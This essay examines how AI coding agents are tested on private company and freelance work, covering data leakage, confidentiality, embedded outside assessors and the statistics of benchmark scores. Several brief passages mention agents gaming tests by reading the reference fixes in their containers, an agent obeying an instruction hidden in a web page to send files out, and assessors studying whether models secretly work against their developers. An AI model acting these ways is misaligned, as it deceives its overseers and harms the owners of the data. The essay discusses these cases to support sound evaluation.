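Testing an agent on private work creates copies of that work. The code goes into a container and then, piece by piece, to the servers that run the model. The agent's log keeps another copy of whatever the agent read. A company has to guard these copies as carefully as the original, and most ways of doing so make the test less realistic or harder for outsiders to check.

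### How code and personal data get out

OpenAI ran its pull-request test without web browsing because it feared that its internal code would leak onto the internet. An agent can leak code without any bad intent. Suppose that while repairing the data loader, it pastes an entire unfamiliar error message into a search engine. The search company now has a record of the file paths, function names and perhaps the name of an unannounced model in that message. An agent might also upload a file to a public debugging site, or follow an instruction hidden in a web page to send its files somewhere.

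Blocking the web prevents all this, but it also stops the model from searching for the error or reading a library's documentation, which the engineer who fixed the loader could have done. OpenAI has not published a score with browsing, so the size of this handicap is unclear. Like the unsolvable problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, the handicap could make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators could reduce it by putting a copy of the documentation in the container. Somebody who hasn't seen the solution should choose what to include, since a folder with only the relevant page would be a hint.

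In the same system card, OpenAI left browsing agents out of its PaperBench results for a different reason. PaperBench asks agents to replicate published AI research, and agents that could browse might find information about the papers online.

Prompts and logs contain secrets too. Meta's developers mention internal tools by name, and an agent that opens a file copies the file's contents into the log. In the simpler of the two harnesses that Jha and colleagues compared, 37% of the agent's tool calls read files. A company can restrict who sees the logs, delete them after a few months, and publish only short excerpts. Jha and colleagues quote a few prompts, including one in which the name of a data type was replaced with `anonymizedType`. Such precautions make failures harder to investigate. An outsider who sees only that an agent failed can't tell whether the repair was bad or the test was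 unfair, and the company may not be able to either once the logs are deleted.

Tickets often include customers' personal details. One for the expenses app might read, "Siobhán O'Brien can't submit her hotel bill, card ending 4471." The evaluator can replace the name and number with invented ones, but a careless replacement may hide the bug. If the app fails on apostrophes, the agent won't be able to reproduce the fault with "Jane Smith". The invented name should keep the apostrophe and the accent, and the evaluator should rerun the fail-to-pass test after the change.

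Comparing models from several developers usually means sending the code to those developers, or to a cloud provider that runs their models. For Harvest, Jha and colleagues ran models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on Meta's private code 1,980 times. A contract can forbid a developer to train on the code or keep it for long, but the code's owner has to trust the developer to comply. Running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the owner's own machines would keep the code in-house, but the comparison would exclude the strongest models. An AI lab has more reason to be careful because the other developers are its competitors. In its system card for o3, OpenAI compares only its own models on its pull requests.

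### Who can give permission for freelance work

A company usually doesn't need anyone else's permission to test agents on its own code. Freelancers, however, often work under contracts that transfer the rights to the client on payment. A freelancer who modelled an engagement ring for a client, for example, may have no right to sell a copy to researchers. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues accepted projects only from freelancers who explicitly confirmed that they had the right to sell them, and paid between $15 and $200 for each project.

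The paper doesn't mention asking the clients for permission. Someone who ordered a bathroom design might have objected to AI companies receiving photographs of their home, and a freelancer may misremember a contract signed years ago. Contacting every client would have been slow, and the ones who refused would probably have been those with the most sensitive work, so the final set would have been less typical. Still, asking seems safer for any work that shows a client's home or finances.

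Mazeika and colleagues anonymised their projects instead. They blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones, so that an agent could still produce work such as a branded advertisement. They excluded most legal work because it contained personal information. Replacing details consistently can take a lot of work. If the tree-care company's voiceover mentions its name, somebody has to edit the recording, the brief and the finished advertisement, or the agent will receive contradictory materials.

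Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private to protect personal information and prevent contamination. The other ten are public, along with the software that graders use to view the work. The researchers say none of the project descriptions can be found by searching, but some of the finished work is partly visible online, so they block certain websites.

"Private" here means unpublished. The companies that make Manus and ChatGPT agent presumably received the brief and input files for each project their agents attempted. Scale Labs warns that future models might train on the ten public projects, but they might also train on those companies' records of the private ones.

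### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can find mistakes in a public test that its makers missed. Datacurve could catch agents reading the fixes in SWE-bench Pro's containers because it could run the containers itself. Nobody outside OpenAI could check OpenAI-Proof Q&A this way, and its unsolvable problems stayed in use for most of a year before OpenAI reported them. Outsiders also can't run other companies' models on a private test. GPT-6 Astra fixed 78% of OpenAI's research bugs, but readers can't find out whether Claude or Gemini would have fixed more.

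The company that publishes a score usually has an interest in whether it is high or low. Cursor benefits when its model does well on CursorBench. On a test of whether a model could speed up AI research, a lab may prefer a low score, because a model below the High threshold needs fewer safeguards. These interests can bias the result even if everyone is honest, because a lab that gets a surprising score will look for faults in the test but may not bother when the score is the one it hoped for.

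A few inspectors bound by confidentiality agreements could check the tasks without putting them on the internet. That would address the main argument for secrecy, which is that publishing the tasks would contaminate them, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. Contamination also matters less once a test is retired, and OpenAI no longer relies on OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The code may still be sensitive, but OpenAI could at least publish how many of the test's 20 problems were unsolvable and what was missing.

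### Checks that keep the tasks private

Publishing the method without the tasks, as Meta did with Harvest, lets readers judge whether the filtering rules are sensible but not whether the scores are right. Because the tools expire, even Meta would struggle to rerun the same test a year later, and an outside inspector would have to come while the tasks still worked.

Releasing a sample shows readers what the work looks like and how demanding the briefs are. But ten projects are far too few to check a score. An agent with a true success rate of 41.3% would complete about four of them on average, and anywhere from one to seven would be unsurprising. If a tenth of all projects were faulty, a random sample of ten would still include none of the faulty ones 35% of the time. An evaluator who picks the sample by hand will probably pick clean examples, which makes faults even harder to find.

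A third party could also hold the tasks and run everyone's models. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI do roughly this with the Remote Labor Index, although Scale AI also sells training data to AI developers. It would be harder with a lab's pull requests, because the third party would need the lab's code and build tools, and would become a target for thieves. METR reports two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the second, attackers probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was accessed, but an organisation that held several labs' code would attract more determined attackers.

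Any of these methods could also include publishing a cryptographic hash of the task set before testing begins, which takes little effort. The hash is a short string, calculated from the files, that changes if anyone alters them. It reveals nothing about the code, but it would let a later inspector confirm that two models faced the same tasks. Readers currently can't confirm this for the scores on OpenAI PRs and Monorepo-Bench.

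### Letting evaluators into the company

A lab can also let outside inspectors examine its code on site. OpenAI argued in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessment helps validate safety claims and protects against blind spots. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both began letting outside researchers work inside their companies.

Under Anthropic's broader arrangement, announced on 15 October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions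 in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Other evaluators have fewer rights. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters also learned that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over reviewers' publications because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But information that is valuable to a competitor may also be important for judging a risk.

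In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up.

Reviewers who rely on confidential evidence can make their work easier to judge by marking which conclusions depend on it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic report, drew on five passages missing from the public version of that report and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that depended on nonpublic evidence, to show readers where they had to trust its judgment.

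OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table summarises the scope of each agreement, as described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
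| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

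OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce must show OpenAI its report in advance and consider similar requests. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The complete report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

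OpenAI can also request delays, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out disclosure periods. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, had already reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a report that describes a way around a safeguard, but it would be harder to justify for one about faulty test questions, since nobody could use that information to cause harm.

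Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say OpenAI has not delivered it. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can often approve the individual researchers and can withhold information from Apollo to protect security or intellectual property. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The criticism seems fair given what Altman promised, and Transluce itself says its access falls short of an employee's.

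### Whether anyone checks the internal tasks

None of these agreements specifically covers tests built from pull requests or research bugs. Transluce's comes closest, because Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's internal evaluations for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting faults in how a task is scored). A planned follow-up in early 2027 would also cover how evaluation results influence decisions to release models. METR's access at Anthropic is probably broad enough to include the company's internal capability tests, though Anthropic has not said that METR will examine them.

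Confidentiality alone doesn't explain this gap. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors can receive source code and evaluation data when their work requires it. OpenAI and the assessors would mainly have to agree to include the task sets in the scope.

The job would be fairly small. OpenAI's debugging evaluation contains 41 bugs. If an engineer needed a day on average to attempt each bug and inspect its grading, a team of six could finish in about seven working days. But a rushed check could miss a lot. Three outside researchers who investigated a security incident involving OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, they considered those agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

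The assessors could report the outcome without revealing any code. Suppose they found that five of the 41 bugs were impossible to solve from the files provided. GPT-6 Astra's 32 successes would then be out of 36, and its score would rise from 78% to 89%. OpenAI's threshold for High is somewhere above 78%, so this correction alone could put the model over it.

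## What a score on real work does and does not show

Outside inspectors can confirm that a test's tasks are solvable and its grading is fair. The score is then a reliable measure of how the agent did on those tasks. But people usually want to know something broader, such as how much of a company's programming the agent could take over, or whether the company would produce more if it did.

### From 1,000 changes to 90 tasks

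Suppose a company's programmers merged 1,000 changes last year, and an evaluator wants to turn them into a benchmark. Automated tests can check 400 of the changes. The evaluator manages to rebuild the environment for 240 of those, finds that 180 of them have stable tests, and keeps the 90 whose requests make sense to an outsider. An agent solves 54 of the 90, so it scores 60%.

The agent solved 54 of the 90 tasks, or 60%, but nobody tried it on the year's other 910 changes, so we can't conclude that it could have made 60% of all 1,000. Its rate over the whole year could be anywhere from 5.4% (54 ÷ 1,000), if it would have failed all 910, to 96.4% ((54 + 910) ÷ 1,000), if it would have solved them all. Even for an agent that solved all 90 tasks, the rate could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

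The true rate is probably not near either extreme, but it needn't be near 60% either, because each filter removes particular kinds of work.

| Filter | Changes left | What it tends to remove |
|---|---|---|
| An automated test can check the result | 400 | Documentation, visual changes, removal of unused code |
| The evaluator can rebuild the environment | 240 | Older changes, large changes to busy parts of the code, work with outside services |
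| The tests are stable | 180 | Code that depends on timing, a network or several programs running at once |
| The request is clear | 90 | Short messages between colleagues, jobs whose aim changed along the way |

Some of the work that the filters remove would be easy for an agent, such as most documentation, and some would be hard, such as faults that appear only when two programs run at the same time. The evaluator therefore can't correct the score by subtracting a few points. Real filters can also be much stricter than these. Meta's pipeline started with tens of thousands of changes and kept 132, less than 1%.

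The evaluator can narrow the range by taking a random sample of the discarded changes and having programmers judge the agent's attempts by hand. If the agent does acceptable work on 20 out of 50, its estimated rate over the whole year is 5.4% + 91% × 40%, or 41.8%. With sampling error, the range is about 30% to 54%, which is still wide but entirely below 60%. The judgments will be less reliable for changes that nobody can rebuild, because the programmers have to read the agent's code without running it.

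In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) advise teams to at least record as gaps any changes with missing requests or tests. Leaving them out without saying so could make the benchmark easier than the work it represents.

### Work that never merged

Even the 1,000 changes leave out work that was abandoned. A programmer might spend three weeks moving the company's search to a new database, discover that searches have become slower, and give up. Nothing is merged, so there is no reference solution to build a task from. An agent given the same request would help most by discovering the problem on the first day. A test built from merged changes can't reward this, because somebody has already shown that every task in it is worth doing, and an agent that always writes code and never objects is not penalized.

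Abandoned work is not rare. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the share of pull requests that never merged rose from 9% to 15% over the study period. Those figures don't include work that programmers dropped before submitting it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a test for small maintenance changes include typical rejections as well as accepted changes. An evaluator could give the agent a request that the team turned down and see whether it raises the same objection, though somebody would have to confirm that the team was right.

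### The margin of error on 32 out of 41

A test is also a sample of the work that does pass the filters. GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 41 bugs in OpenAI's debugging evaluation, or 78.05%. With 41 other bugs of the same kind, it would probably have scored a little higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the tasks as random draws from a much larger collection and estimating the success rate on that collection. The simplest method uses the standard error, where p is the score and n the number of tasks:

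standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.7805 × 0.2195 ÷ 41) = 0.065

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 65% to 91%.

This method is too confident for small tests, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found by simulating thousands of them. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The method fails completely for a model that solves every task, because it then gives a margin of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval, in which z is 1.96:

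(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 32 out of 41, this is 0.756 ± 0.124, or roughly 63% to 88%.

Astra scored below OpenAI's threshold for High (at least 80.5%), but the interval extends well above 80.5%, so the model's true success rate on such bugs could easily be above that too. A cautious developer would compare the threshold with the top of the interval instead of the score.

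Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but bugs from the same project tend to resemble one another. An agent that understands one experiment's code may solve all its bugs, and one that doesn't may solve none. Miller gives the example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for shared passages made the standard error three times as large. A common approximation for groups of equal size is:

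effective number of tasks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r)

m is the number of tasks per group, and r is the correlation between results within a group. If the 41 bugs came from ten projects, about four from each, and r were 0.3, they would give about as much information as 21 independent bugs. The interval would widen to about 57–90%.

No formula of this kind can extend the result to other companies, because all 41 bugs come from OpenAI and a single workplace gives no information about how much workplaces differ. They may differ a lot. Even within the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools raised developers' output by 44% in newer repositories and by only about 12% in older ones.

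Two models are easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks. Suppose an older model solves 26 of the 41 bugs and a newer one solves 32. If the newer model solved everything the older one did plus six more, chance is an unlikely explanation, because if two equally good models differed on six bugs, all six would favor the same model only about 3% of the time. But if the newer model solved 12 bugs that the older one missed and missed six that the older one solved, equally good models would split at least that unevenly about 24% of the time. The totals are the same in both cases, so Miller recommends that developers also report the differences task by task.

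### The same label on different work

Companies announcing new models often cite different tests. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026), Berndt, Ralph and colleagues collected the nine coding benchmarks in the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Only two of the nine appeared in all three reports. Of the eight with enough documentation to analyse, only two explicitly stated what ability they were meant to measure.

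A shared label doesn't make two benchmarks comparable. Shayanfar and colleagues examined 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks, of which two consist mainly of bug fixes and three of new features. The three feature benchmarks ask for quite different work:

- FEA-Bench uses pull requests that added functions or classes, and tells the agent what to call them and what they should do.
- FeatBench uses changes inside existing functions and gives no such hints.
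- FeatureBench deletes at least 100 lines from a working program and has the agent restore what they did.

To compare the benchmarks, Shayanfar and colleagues measured three properties of each reference solution. Spread is the share of the repository's folders that the change reaches. Novelty is the share of added lines among all added and deleted lines, so a change that adds 90 lines and deletes 10 has a novelty of 0.9. Centrality combines how much other code is connected to the affected code, how often programmers have recently changed it, and how complex it is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these properties, and the two bug-fixing benchmarks differed on all three.

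These differences probably affect scores. Shayanfar and colleagues ran six combinations of model and harness on every task, and all six succeeded more often on changes with low spread and low centrality. An agent will therefore tend to score higher on a benchmark with many such changes. The study doesn't prove that high spread and centrality cause failures, since the benchmarks also use different repositories and hints. Still, an agent that scores 60% on one feature benchmark isn't necessarily better than an agent that scores 45% on another.

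Scores from different versions of one benchmark have the same problem, so Jain advises comparing CursorBench scores only within a version. OpenAI warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that safety test scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it keeps changing the graders and data. Its revised version of MLE-Bench, the set of machine-learning competitions, ranks each solution against strong solutions that OpenAI produced with extra computing power, so a score depends on how good those solutions are.

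A score also depends on the harness, the system around the model. *Position* (2026), an essay on coding benchmarks, argues that changing one component of the harness can shift the score about as much as switching to the next generation of model.

### Much more code and a few more releases

If agents complete more tasks, companies should eventually produce more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this effect among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

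| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by as much as 180%, but releases, the numbered versions that people can install, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which is low and means that more of one can't easily make up for a lack of the other.

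A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. Take one stage of production in which code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25:

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, as long as human effort stays the same.

The study is good evidence that output does not grow in proportion to the amount of code written. It is weaker evidence of how much value is lost between writing code and releasing it, because each release may now contain more improvements than before. The study also excludes companies' internal software. In addition, the developers chose when to adopt the tools.

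Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people use the extra software. The number of new apps rose on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores but changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four sites. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. These figures also leave out software that people build only for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) also finds more public activity since coding agents appeared, but cautions that this does not establish how much more usable software people produced.

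### A company that doubled its pull requests

A study by He and colleagues used private data from one company to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for other changes at the company, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied the monthly rate by about 1.5.

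The typical pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise. These results support the claim that a willing company with a generous budget can get many more changes accepted without a sudden drop in quality. This company did need a generous budget, because its spending on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

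The flat revert rate is only modestly reassuring, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written reviewer comment fell from 39% to 21%. He et al. state that their checks do not show the value of the added code.

Neither study directly tests whether a model with a higher benchmark score is worth more to an employer. Demirer et al. found that the gains followed the timing of major model launches, which suggests that better models help. He et al. could not separate the effect of new models from the company's growing use of AI. When they tested an invented launch date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

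A finished task can also be worth very little. An agent might build the online shop's price alert and meet all ten requirements. Someone still has to review the code, release it, tell customers about it, and deal with complaints when a price goes back up an hour after the email. If only twelve customers ever set an alert, the shop has gained almost nothing and has one more feature to maintain. A benchmark would count this task the same as one that doubled sales, and the two might also pay the same as freelance jobs.

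### A guide to automation, or only to what is easy to package

One view is that scores on real work are still the best available guide to how much AI can automate. The alternatives do have serious weaknesses, since interview questions leave out most of the job and studies of output arrive late. For example, the data from He and colleagues end in April 2026, several model generations ago, whereas researchers can run a benchmark on a new model the day it appears.

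The opposing view is that these scores cover only the work that is easy to turn into benchmark tasks. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but Slinko and colleagues found that they make up only 44.8% of the messages in longer sessions with JetBrains' agent. The other messages include planning, which nobody can reliably check automatically. Berndt and colleagues add that passing tests does not show that an agent can understand requirements, design a system or maintain one. Jain concedes that even the longer tasks in CursorBench's third version fit into a single session, and expects most development to move to agents that work for much longer.

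The second view is right that the score doesn't show what share of a job AI can do. A score of 60% on 90 selected tasks can't support a claim about 1,000 changes, and programmers do many things that never become a change. But the first view is right that the score can be used to compare models on the same tasks and to establish the minimum an agent can do. The company in the example knows that the agent can produce 54 changes that pass their tests, which no interview question could establish.

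Whether progress on packaged tasks carries over to the rest of the work remains in dispute. There is some evidence that it does, as the best model's results also improved on Epoch AI's hand-graded jobs. People may also become less of a bottleneck. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, although nobody measured what those reviews missed.

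A company can check this by having people grade each new model on the same random sample of discarded changes. Suppose the next model raises the score on the 90 tasks from 60% to 80%, but its success rate on the hand-graded sample rises only from 40% to 42%. The estimated success rate over all 1,000 changes would then rise from 41.8% to 45.4%, a gain of 3.6 points compared with 20 points on the benchmark.
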